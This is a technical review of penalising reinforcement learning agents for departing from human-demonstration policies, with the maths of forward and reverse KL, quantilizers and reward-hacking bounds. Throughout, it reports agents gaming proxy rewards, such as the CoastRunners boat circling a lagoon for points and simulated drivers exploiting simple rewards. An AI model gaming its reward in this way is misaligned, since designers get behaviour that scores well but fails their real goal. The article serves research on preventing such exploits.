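# Anchoring reinforcement learning to human demonstrations in games, driving and robotics

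## Why learning agents are tied to human behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a traffic simulator or a robot's workbench, and receives a numerical reward based on how well it does. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. Many designers also train a model to imitate recorded human behaviour, then penalise the agent for departing from that model as it learns. Such agents have played StarCraft II and Diplomacy, driven simulated cars through recorded traffic and mined diamonds in Minecraft. The penalty is widely used, but it is less clear how well it prevents agents from earning reward in unintended ways or behaving bizarrely, and how much it reduces their performance.

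Training adjusts the agent's policy, a rule that gives a probability for each available action in the current situation. The policy is now usually a neural network. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) derives, step by step, one large family of algorithms in which the agent tries something, adds up the reward that followed, and makes actions more likely if they came before high totals and less likely if they came before low ones. This procedure doesn't take into account how a person would carry the mug.

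### Copying people, and where it breaks down

The most direct way to produce human-like behaviour is to copy it without using a reward. Behaviour cloning does this by training a model to predict what a person would do. Engineers collect recordings that pair each situation with the action a person took, choose a model, and adjust it until its predictions match the recorded actions as closely as possible. A major advantage is that nobody has to write a reward function, which Gammelli and colleagues warn is hard to design and easy to exploit by accident.

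The clone learns from recordings in which each situation resulted from a human's actions, but when it acts for itself, each situation results from its own. Suppose a cloned driver steers a little too far to the right. The car is now closer to the kerb than the people in the recordings usually drove, so the clone has few examples to go on and its next action is more likely to be wrong, which takes the car somewhere even less familiar. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how such small errors compound until the learner's path bears little resemblance to the expert's. On a physical robot, this process can end abruptly. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that one failed attempt can break something or put the robot in a position where its plan no longer works.

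*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the standard worst case for behavioural cloning, in which total error grows with the square of the number of steps. An early mistake can spoil every step after it, so doubling the length of the task doubles both the chances to make a mistake and the number of steps a mistake can spoil. But the same paper notes that practitioners have often found cloning effective, and that plain cloning does well on commonly used benchmarks if the model is flexible enough.

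Driving is one area where imitation alone does not work well, even when a model predicts human actions accurately. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained a model to imitate drivers from 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Tested on one recorded moment at a time, the model matched 97 to 99% of the human actions. When it controlled all the cars in the same 200 traffic scenes, only about half of them reached their destinations, and 14% collided. Compounding error probably explains only part of this failure, because the data was also flawed. The researchers had to infer the drivers' steering and acceleration from their positions, and replaying those inferred actions in the simulator sent cars off the road more than 12% of the time.

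Clones can also be weak. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a model cloned from roughly 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos. A proficient player can make a crafting table in under a minute, but the model averaged 0.19 in an hour of play. The human contractors who played for the project averaged 5.44.

### What a reward leaves open

Relying on reward instead of copying human data can leave unwanted behaviour unpenalised. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use a very simple driving reward: plus one for reaching the destination, minus one for a collision or for leaving the road, and zero otherwise. They point out that an agent whose only goal is to arrive safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road, because nothing in the reward rules these out. They do not report that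 their agents did this, but the agents they trained on reward alone did drive very fast, thread through narrow gaps and swerve around other cars.

The agents drive fast because reinforcement learning normally discounts reward that comes later, so an agent that arrives sooner scores higher. A human driver wants to be on time but has no interest in saving every possible second. The agents can end up on the wrong side of the road because of self-play, a form of training where the other agents are copies of the learner. The copies all arrive safely whether they all keep left or all keep right. Cornelisse and Vinitsky note that such agents have no prior reason to prefer either side, and that they may drive much closer together than human reaction times would allow, since each one faces only drivers exactly like itself. A great many ways of driving therefore earn the top score, and the score doesn't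 distinguish the human way from the rest.

A designer could write a more detailed reward function. For a self-driving car, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) lists arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic laws among the factors it would have to include. Many of these factors are hard to measure, and all must be weighted against one another. This approach can work up to a point. GIGAFLOW, a driving system trained in self-play without human data, produced naturalistic driving, but according to Cornelisse and colleagues it needed nine individually tuned reward terms and several ways of randomising the simulator.

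### The penalty

The compromise is to combine reward with imitation. The policy in training, called the agent policy π, is trained to maximise its reward minus λ times its distance from a human-like policy, called the anchor policy τ. The anchor is usually a behaviour clone that the designers freeze before reinforcement learning begins. When the penalty weight λ is zero, the agent learns from reward alone, and when it is very large, the agent can do little except imitate the anchor. For the distance, most designers use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of action probabilities departs from another. The exact form of the KL divergence greatly affects what the penalty forbids.

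The anchor is itself a clone, with all the weaknesses of clones. In a typical set-up, the agent is compared with the anchor in the situations the agent reaches, including some that the recordings hardly cover, where the anchor is a poor guide. The scheme still works because the agent is also trained on the reward. In the 2024 driving experiments, the anchored agents left the road far less often than the recorded actions did on replay, so reinforcement learning had evidently overridden much of the anchor's poor guidance.

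### Three reasons for one formula

People who add the penalty do not all want the same thing from it.

Some researchers tie an agent to human behaviour to preserve skills. A cloned policy may contain abilities that become useful only late in a task, and reinforcement learning can erase them before then. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the target was a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, which requires a long chain of other items. The clone had seen people smelt iron in furnaces, but smelting earns no reward until the agent has gathered wood, made tools and mined ore. While training adjusts the network to chop trees better, it also disturbs what the network learned about furnaces. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) shows in a toy model that learning in the states an agent visits early damages its behaviour in states it reaches later. A penalty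 for departing from the clone preserves the late skills until the agent can use them. Without the penalty, progress in the Minecraft experiment stalled after 100,000 episodes at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables; with it, the agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes. An agent that started from random behaviour earned almost no reward, which is why this rationale is called exploration as often as memory. Robotics researchers now give the same reason. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites the Minecraft result when it describes forgetting as a major difficulty in training large robot policies.

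Others penalise departures from human behaviour to stop agents from exploiting flaws in the reward. The agent trains on a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the outcome the designers want. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under some familiar pattern of behaviour. Their example is a simulator in which a few automated cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. As long as everybody drives more or less like a person, higher speed goes with shorter commutes. An agent that maximises speed by any means breaks this correlation, and commutes end up worse than if it had copied the ordinary driving policy. The penalty is meant to keep the agent close enough to familiar behaviour for the proxy to remain reliable. Trainers of language models use the same formula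 for this purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains the penalty there as a guard against policies that exploit errors in a learned reward.

The remaining reason is compatibility with people. Keeping left is a sound convention, not a lost skill or an exploit, but it is dangerous in a country where people keep right. When many conventions score equally well, anchoring the agent to a policy cloned from local drivers can make it more likely to choose theirs.

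A single project may have more than one of these aims. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) justifies its use of human data both by the difficulty of discovering new strategies and by the wish for robust play against likely human opponents. Success at one aim is very weak evidence of success at the others, even though the formula is the same in every case, because success looks different each time. If the penalty preserves skills, the anchored agent should earn more of the reward it trains on, as it did in Minecraft. If the penalty suppresses an exploit, the agent should earn less of that reward and do better on the true one. Compatibility may not show up in either reward until the agent interacts with people, or with a stand-in for them such as recorded human drivers. The Minecraft comparison counted items obtained,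 which is the training reward itself, so it could not have detected the suppression of an exploit.

How long a penalty is needed also depends on its purpose. One that protects a skill can shrink once the agent has learned the skill's value, but one that keeps the agent from using an exploit has to stay for as long as the exploit exists.

### Exploits, unrealistic behaviour and new solutions

An exploit is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also score points for hitting targets along the course. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but scored on average 20% more than human players without ever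 finishing the race.

Unrealistic behaviour is behaviour that people would not show, whether or not it does harm. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on simulated traffic, gives the example of a car that accelerates unnaturally to reach its goal. If the car arrives without hitting anything, whether it has failed depends on what the simulation is for. If engineers want stand-ins for human drivers to test an automated car against, resemblance to people is part of the true reward, so the unnatural acceleration is a failure.

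A legitimate new solution also departs from what people do, but it serves the true goal. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that is now famous as Move 37. The move was a type called a shoulder hit, played on the fifth line of the board, though players learn from childhood to play it on the third or fourth. Some onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and human players have since adopted the idea.

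The penalty measures only distance from human behaviour, which does not reliably separate exploits from inventions. Move 37 and the lagoon exploit are both far from what people do, so the penalty discourages both. Some exploits, however, are typical human behaviour. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) mention the student who copies another's homework to get the right answers. If the reference policy were cloned from such students, copying would incur no penalty. They place undesirable loopholes and desirable inventions on one spectrum and say that there is no objective way to tell them apart. Dharna and colleagues add that the same optimisation process produces both.

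An agent anchored to human behaviour can still be original. Diplodocus, an agent for a version of the board game Diplomacy without conversation, trained with substantial human priors but still found strategies that experts avoid, such as playing Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with fleets, and it did very well with them. How original an anchored agent can be presumably depends on the penalty weight and on how much reward its new strategies bring.

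An experiment with an anchor should show both what the penalty suppressed and how it affected success at the task. Ending up closer to the human data is not enough to show the first, since the penalty pushes the agent there by construction. Better evidence is a particular exploit or oddity that appears without the penalty and fades with it. For exploits, the experiment should also measure the true reward, using a measure the agent did not train on. Cornelisse and Vinitsky report both sides in one of their comparisons, where the anchored drivers stayed 60% closer to the recorded human paths and reached their goals about 1% less often. The penalty can also improve performance, as in Minecraft, where only the agent without it got stuck. If the penalty keeps an agent from finding a good new solution, that loss is much harder to measure, because it shows up only if another agent, trained with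 a weaker anchor or none, finds the solution.

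## Forms of the penalty and what each one forbids

Penalising an agent for straying from human behaviour requires choosing how to measure the distance and in which situations to measure it. Two papers can both describe their method as a KL penalty to a human policy but differ on both choices, so the same exploit can incur a large penalty in one and almost none in the other.

### The two directions of KL

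Take a single situation. The anchor gives each available action a the probability τ(a), and the agent gives it π(a). The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities. It has two versions, because either policy can supply the weights for the average:

Forward KL: KL(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) · ln[τ(a) / π(a)]

Reverse KL: KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

The sums run over all actions. Both versions are zero when the policies match and positive otherwise, and the values are in nats because the logarithm is natural. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains that "forward" means the fixed distribution comes first and the one that training changes comes second.

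Suppose the agent has two options, the ordinary human action and an exploit. The anchor gives the exploit a probability of 0.001, but the agent has learned to use it half the time. Reverse KL is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.999), or about 2.76 nats. Forward KL is 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.5) + 0.001 · ln(0.001/0.5), or about 0.69 nats. If the anchor gives the exploit a probability of zero, reverse KL becomes infinite because it divides by zero, while forward KL stays at about 0.69.

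Forward KL hardly changes because the exploit's term is weighted by τ(a), which is tiny or zero. The penalty increases only because the exploit takes probability away from the human action. If the anchor never uses the exploit and the agent uses it with probability p, the forward KL is −ln(1 − p), which is 0.01 nats when p is 1% and 0.11 when p is 10%. An agent that acts ten times a second could therefore use the exploit about once every ten seconds with a penalty of only 0.01 nats per step.

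A very small forward KL limits how often the agent can do anything new. *TMPO* (2026) cites a standard inequality by which a forward KL below δ keeps every action's probability within √(δ/2) of its probability under the reference policy, so a KL of 0.02 allows a gap of at most 0.1. But this limit applies equally to harmless changes and to exploits.

When the agent never takes an action that humans sometimes take, forward KL is infinite but reverse KL can stay finite. For example, if people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, and the agent always passes on the left, reverse KL is ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

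The effect on training follows the same pattern. Training adjusts a score for each action, which the network converts into a probability. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* gives the derivatives with respect to these scores. Under forward KL, the pull on an action's score is π(a) − τ(a), which is 0.499 for the exploit above and 0.5 if the anchor gives it zero probability. For a human action that the agent almost never takes, the pull back is close to the action's human probability. Under reverse KL, the pull on the exploit is about 1.7, but every pull is multiplied by π(a), so it approaches zero for an action the agent has stopped taking.

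Forward KL discourages the agent from dropping human actions but does not forbid new ones, which gives designers who want to preserve skills a reason to prefer it. Reverse KL penalizes new actions heavily and the loss of human ones only lightly, so designers who worry about exploits have a reason to choose it instead. In work on language models, *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) uses forward KL because it leaves room to go beyond the reference, which in that case is only a rough heuristic.

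The direction of the KL penalty does not always matter much. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) anchor game-playing agents when they choose a move, rather than during training. In chess and Go they use ordinary tree search guided by a model of human moves, which approximately maximises value minus an implicit forward KL penalty. Their Diplomacy algorithm uses reverse KL. They report that for their purposes the direction mattered less than having some reasonable form of regularisation. One likely reason, at least in Diplomacy, is that their agent considers only moves that are fairly likely under the human model, so actions with almost no human probability, where the two directions differ most, seldom come up.

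### How much reward it takes to buy an exploit

For a single decision, it is possible to work out exactly what the best policy under reverse KL looks like. The agent maximises

Σ π(a) · r(a) − λ · Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / τ(a)]

where r(a) is the reward for action a and the probabilities must add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the usual derivation. Add a multiplier μ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to π(a), and set the result to zero:

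r(a) − λ · (ln[π(a) / τ(a)] + 1) + μ = 0

Rearranging gives ln π(a) = ln τ(a) + r(a)/λ + a constant that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials,

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(r(a)/λ)

The best policy is the human policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. This result is well known, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) cites versions going back to 2010.

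If τ(a) is zero, no reward can offset the penalty for taking action a. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that even as the penalty weight shrinks towards zero, the policy settles on the best action among those the reference allows. In practice this ban rarely applies to discrete actions, because a cloned network normally gives every action a nonzero probability.

If the exploit has even a small probability under the human policy, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for using it. When the exploit earns 9 more than the human action and τ is 0.001 as before, the odds of the exploit against the human action are (0.001/0.999) · exp(9/λ). The odds are even when 9/λ equals ln 999, which is about 6.91, so the exploit becomes more likely than the human action once λ falls below about 1.30. The agent uses the exploit 2% of the time when λ is 3, 8% when λ is 2, and 89% when λ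 is 1.

In general, the critical penalty weight λ is the reward gain divided by the logarithm of how many times likelier the human action is. Doubling an exploit's gain from 9 to 18 therefore doubles the critical weight. If the gain stays at 9 but people's probability of using the exploit falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the critical weight only halves, to 0.65. A designer who does not know how much an undiscovered exploit might earn cannot tell what weight is safe, however unusual the behaviour would look.

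The forward penalty has a different optimum. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives it as

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (μ − r(a))

where μ is again whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. With the same rewards and the same anchor, the exploit overtakes the human action at a λ of about 4.5, so it takes more than three times the weight to hold it back. When λ is 3, the agent exploits 67% of the time, against 2% under reverse KL. It makes almost no difference whether the anchor gives the exploit 0.001 or zero.

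But as λ falls, the human action loses probability more slowly under forward KL. When λ is 0.5, the agent still takes the human action about 6% of the time, compared with about once in 66,000 decisions under reverse KL. The paper proves that one option still gets nearly all the probability if the reward gap is large enough, and in this example the exploit reaches 99% when λ falls to about 0.09.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows another way to read the reverse-KL result. If a policy's score is its reward minus the penalty, any policy π scores exactly λ · KL(π‖π*) less than the optimal policy π*. Maximising the score is therefore the same as moving towards π*, which is the human policy reweighted by reward. This differs from the human policy unless every action earns the same reward.

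In tasks with many steps, r(a) has to reflect an action's long-run consequences. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a robot policy but replaces the reward with the advantage, which measures how much better an action turns out than the reference policy's usual result. It then simplifies the formula by giving successful attempts a weight of one and failed attempts a weight of zero. The Diplomacy algorithm of Jacob and colleagues repeats the calculation over many rounds and approaches τ(a) · exp(v(a)/λ), where v(a) is the action's average value so far.

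### A penalty on the states the agent visits

For the usual comparison with a frozen clone in the states the agent reaches, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, write the objective as the expected value of

Σ γ^t · [r(s_t, a_t) − λ · KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ τ(·|s_t))]

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Since the penalty sits inside the sum of future rewards, training takes later penalties into account, and the agent can learn to avoid states in which it would have to depart from the anchor.

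Other designers add the penalty directly to the training loss at each visited state, which leaves out this effect. Cornelisse and Vinitsky minimise

(1 − λ) · L_PPO + λ · KL(τ‖π)

where L_PPO is the loss of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Their simulated drivers choose from 651 combinations of steering and acceleration, few enough to compute the KL exactly. Their λ runs from zero to one, so their setting of 0.06 cannot be compared directly with the threshold of 1.30 above, which in any case depends on the scale of the rewards. They use the forward direction. The penalty therefore draws probability towards what people do, without any special charge for manoeuvres that no person would attempt.

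Forward KL also appears under other names. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) trains a student agent to match a teacher, which is an earlier agent rather than a person. It adds a penalty of λ times the cross-entropy, −Σ τ(a) · ln π(a), on the student's own trajectories. The cross-entropy differs from forward KL only by a term that doesn't depend on the student, so training on either has the same effect. *PIRLNav* (2023), which trains agents to search homes for objects, in one experiment replaces PPO's usual entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices random, with a KL penalty to a frozen clone. The swap is natural because, as Rudner and colleagues note, an entropy bonus is equivalent to a reverse KL penalty whose anchor treats all actions as equally likely.

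A penalty on visited states also applies in states where the recordings contain few examples for the anchor to learn from, and the anchor's output may not reveal this. When actions are continuous, like the movements of a robot hand, a clone typically outputs a bell curve over possible actions. Rudner and colleagues examined such a clone on a door-opening task and found that the curve was narrow near the demonstrations and its width fell almost to zero away from them, when it should have grown.

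Reverse KL grows with the square of the gap between the agent's and anchor's mean actions, divided by the square of the anchor's width. Suppose a cloned driver serves as the anchor, its mean steering angle differs from the agent's by 3 degrees, and both have a standard deviation of 1 degree. Reverse KL is then 4.5 nats. If the anchor's standard deviation shrinks to 0.1 degrees, the same gap gives about 497 nats. An anchor that narrows away from the demonstrations therefore penalizes disagreement most where it has the least evidence. Setting a minimum width keeps the penalty from becoming extremely large, but Rudner and colleagues argue that it would still pull the agent towards bad actions. They recommend an anchor whose width grows away from the demonstrations, which weakens the penalty there.

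Designers can also choose the states by hand. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, train a StarCraft II agent with a term that pulls it towards a policy cloned from human replays. They add a forward KL penalty only in a few critical states, where the teacher is a set of if-then rules about the game, such as which building a player needs before producing a certain unit. A rule gives zero probability to all but one or a few actions, so reverse KL would be infinite for any agent with some chance of taking another action.

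### A cloning loss on the recorded data

It is also possible to do without a frozen anchor and keep training the agent on the recordings while it learns from reward. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, do this for driving. They maximise

E[Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t)] + λ · E_D[ln π(a|s)]

where E means an average, R is the reward, and D is the set of recorded human states and actions. The added term is ordinary behaviour cloning, and maximising it amounts to minimising the forward KL from the human data to the agent, in the recorded states.

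Outside those states, only the reward trains the agent. Lu and colleagues intend this, since demonstrations are scarcest in rare and dangerous situations, where a reward for avoiding collisions is a better guide. But it is a serious gap when the aim is to suppress exploits. If no recorded player ever circled the CoastRunners lagoon, the cloning loss does not directly affect what the agent does there, though the network may generalise from other states.

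*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* defines two penalties with the same forward KL. One averages it over stored states from pre-training, and the other over states the agent has just collected. The stored states are a better choice for preserving skills, because the agent keeps training on late stages of the task that it no longer reaches.

### Rewards for resembling people

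A designer can instead make likeness to humans part of the reward. *SPACeR* adds α · ln τ(a|s) to the task reward for each action taken, so the less likely an action is under the human model τ, the larger the penalty. This is close to a reverse KL penalty, but averaged over the agent's choices, ln τ(a|s) equals −KL(π‖τ) minus the entropy of π, so the term also penalizes the agent for being unpredictable.

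When this reward is used alone, the steep curve in the earlier example becomes a sudden jump. The exploit is now worth 9 + α · ln 0.001, or 9 − 6.91α, and the human action is worth almost zero. The best policy therefore always uses the exploit when α is below about 1.30, the same threshold as before, and never uses it when α is above that. Among ordinary actions that earn equal task reward, the agent does best by always picking the most common one, though real drivers vary. *SPACeR* also includes a separate forward KL term, −β · KL(τ‖π), which counteracts this loss of variety. Its anchor takes the whole traffic scene as input, while each agent observes only what lies within 50 metres.

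A reward can also compare longer stretches of behaviour. To train AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent, Vinyals and colleagues sample the opening build order (the first 20 units and buildings) from a human game. They reward the agent according to how few changes would turn its build order into the human one. This reward is active only a quarter of the time. It constrains the overall plan but not how the agent moves its units.

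A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations. It estimates D(s,a), the probability that a given state and action came from a person, and the agent can earn, for example,

r(s,a) + α · ln D(s,a)

If the classifier sees equal amounts of human and agent data and learns perfectly, its output D(s,a) equals ρ_H(s,a) / [ρ_H(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)], where ρ_H and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the people and the agent. Lu and colleagues describe two methods that use such a classifier, GAIL and MGAIL, which were designed for imitation without a task reward.

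Unlike a KL penalty on actions, the discriminator also takes into account where the agent is. A person already in the lagoon might make each turn of the wheel that the agent makes, in which case the action penalty is small. The discriminator can still mark the behaviour as non-human, because people do not spend the race in the lagoon. But it can only penalise differences it can detect, and it changes as the agent changes, so the agent's reward keeps shifting during training.

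### Hard restrictions

A designer can remove unusual actions instead of penalising them. The agent then maximises r(a) over a list C(s) of the actions to which the clone assigns the highest probability in state s. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues list up to 30 likely actions for each player. The agent cannot choose an exploit that is missing from the list, however high its reward, but it can choose a listed exploit without penalty, even if it is the least likely of the 30. A list alone is therefore a weak way to make an agent human-like, and Jacob and colleagues combine it with a KL penalty on the choice among the listed actions.

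With continuous actions, the agent can edit the clone's proposal within a fixed limit:

a = a_τ + δ, with |δ| ≤ ε

Here a_τ is the action the clone proposes, δ is the agent's correction, and ε is the largest correction allowed. A small ε prevents a large departure at any single step, but small corrections in the same direction can still add up to a large departure over many steps.

### Starting from the clone is a separate choice

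Many anchored agents also begin reinforcement learning as a copy of the clone, but this starting point is separate from the penalty. Vinyals and colleagues use both in AlphaStar, starting it from the policy trained on human games and then continually minimising the KL divergence between that policy and the current one.

The penalty can be used without starting from a clone, and vice versa. The *SPACeR* agent has about 65,000 parameters, far fewer than the driving model that anchors it, so it cannot start as a copy of that model. The main method in *PIRLNav* fine-tunes a clone with reinforcement learning and no KL penalty, which the paper uses only in a comparison.

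Starting from a clone does not change which policy earns the highest score. If an agent initially tries the exploit about once in a thousand decisions and trains only on reward, each success makes the exploit more likely, and no term in the objective pulls the agent back toward the clone. This start can delay discovery of the exploit, and the agent may stay fairly human-like if training ends early.

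A penalty tied to a moving reference doesn't hold the agent near human behaviour either. In the last part of training, Han and colleagues also keep their agent close to a saved copy of itself from the previous training period, which is replaced about every 12 hours. This limits how fast the agent changes, but not how far it eventually drifts.

### The forms compared

| Form | Where it acts | What it leaves open |
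|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL to a frozen clone | States the agent visits | Dropping human actions; rare actions with a large enough reward |
| Forward KL to a frozen clone | States the agent visits, or stored states | New actions, as long as human ones keep some probability |
| Cloning loss | Recorded states | Behaviour in states outside the recordings |
| Reward of ln τ(a) | Actions the agent takes | Loss of variety; rare actions with a large enough reward |
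| Discriminator | States and actions the agent visits | Differences the classifier cannot detect |
| List of likely actions | Every decision | Any listed action, however unusual |
| Limited edits to the clone's action | Every decision | Small changes that add up |

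## Mathematical results: what closeness to a human policy guarantees

A small penalty means that the agent acts much like the anchor, but designers usually care more about how much harm the agent can still do. For a single decision, there is a simple bound on that harm. The bound gets weaker when the agent makes many decisions in a row, and weaker still when the anchor is only an estimate of what people do.

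### A bound for one decision

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proved a result about an idealised agent called a quantilizer. The agent takes τ, the distribution of actions that people would choose, ranks the actions by proxy reward, and keeps only the top fraction q. It then picks at random from that fraction, in the same proportions as people would. When q is 1, it imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a pure maximiser restricted to actions that people sometimes take.

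Let c(a) be the cost of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and assume it is never negative. If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing a, the proof takes two lines:

Q(a) ≤ τ(a)/q for every action a

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ τ(a) · c(a)

The first line holds because the remaining actions have a total probability of q under τ, so dividing by q makes their probabilities sum to one. The second line follows from multiplying both sides by the cost and summing over all actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives two examples. Picking from the top 10% has an average cost at most 10 times that of acting like people, and picking from the top 1% has an average cost at most 100 times as high.

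The designer does not have to know the cost, since the bound holds for every possible cost at once. But the bound is useful only if people rarely do the harmful thing, because ten times a large cost is also large. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if people lose at most k on average through whatever the proxy omits, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. Halving q therefore improves the guarantee only if it raises the expected proxy reward by more than it raises k/q.

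The bound also covers only hidden harms. People may do valuable things that the proxy omits, such as letting another car merge, and the top tenth of actions by proxy reward might include none of them. Carey proves that if the omitted part of the true reward can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simple simulated tasks. They beat agents that maximised the proxy in all three, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied in theory.

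A KL penalty gives less protection than a quantilizer, even for a single decision. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a reverse KL of at most ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. If people use an exploit once in a thousand decisions, this quantilizer uses it at most once in a hundred. An agent that only has to keep its reverse KL below 2.30 nats can use the exploit 43% of the time, because KL limits an average over actions and the agent can use up the whole limit on one of them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training language models with automatic checkers, notes that a KL limit does keep the exploit probability small when both the limit and the reference policy's exploit probability are small.

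### Small departures over many steps

The quantilizer bound still holds over a long task if each "action" is a plan for the whole task. But nobody can rank complete plans for a StarCraft game, and quantilizing each move separately makes the caps multiply. With q = 0.1, a single move can become 10 times as likely as it is among people, a particular pair of moves 100 times as likely, and a particular sequence of ten moves 10 billion times as likely. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the method's known weaknesses.

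KL penalties on individual actions have a similar problem. Suppose a human driver makes a certain dangerous error with probability 0.0001 per step, and the agent makes it with probability 0.01. The reverse KL per step is

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats

Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one error is about 2% for the human (1 − 0.9999^200) and about 87% for the agent (1 − 0.99^200). If λ is 1, the agent has a net gain whenever the riskier driving earns more than 0.036 extra reward per step. The forward KL is even smaller, about 0.009 nats.

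The total is harder to overlook than the average, since 200 steps at 0.036 nats add up to about 7 nats. But the total can be the same for a harmless habit repeated 200 times and a small bias that gradually leads the agent into danger. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin. The program can stay close to the anchor by giving only slightly less insulin at each dose, yet still let the patient's blood sugar move far outside the healthy range.

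### A guarantee based on where the agent goes

Their remedy is to compare the policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there:

μ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a)]

The indicator 1(...) equals one when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and zero otherwise. The discount γ gives later visits less weight, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. A policy's return J(π,R) is then the average of the reward R over this distribution.

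Write R for the true reward and R̃ for the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the two have a correlation r, greater than zero, over the states and actions that the anchor τ visits. Their Theorem 5.1 says that

[J(π,R) − J(τ,R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π,R̃) − J(τ,R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √[(1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π‖μ_τ)] }

The left side is the agent's gain in true reward over the anchor, divided by σ_R, the standard deviation of the true reward under the anchor. The first term in the curly brackets is the gain in proxy reward, scaled the same way. The term after the minus sign is a penalty that shrinks as the correlation rises. It contains the chi-squared divergence χ², which is the average of μ_π/μ_τ − 1 over the agent's states and actions. If the agent does anything the anchor never does, χ² is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

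Suppose r is 0.8, χ² is 1, and the agent's proxy reward is 0.9 standard deviations above the anchor's. The penalty is √0.36, or 0.6, so the true reward must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, about 0.38 standard deviations. If r is 0.3 instead, the penalty is about 0.95, which makes the bound negative, so the true reward may have fallen.

The proof uses the part of the proxy reward that the true reward does not explain, which is the standardised proxy reward minus r times the standardised true reward. Under the anchor, this residual has mean zero and variance 1 − r². Its mean can change when the agent visits different states, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it changes by at most the residual's standard deviation under the anchor times √χ². Rearranging this bound gives the theorem.

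The same inequality shows that the guarantee requires a large proxy gain. In standardised units, no policy's proxy gain can exceed √χ², and the bound is positive only if the gain is more than √(1 − r²) times this maximum. That threshold is 60% of the maximum when r is 0.8 and 95% when r is 0.3.

Multiplying out the terms gives the training objective, proxy reward minus λ · √χ², where λ = σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²). The anchor has a penalised gain of zero, so the policy with the highest penalised score cannot have a lower true reward than the anchor. This rules out reward hacking, which Laidlaw and colleagues define as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the anchor. But r depends on the true reward, which the designer usually cannot measure. Setting λ to σ_R̃ would be safe for any positive correlation, but then no policy can score higher than the anchor, so the objective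 gives the agent no incentive to improve.

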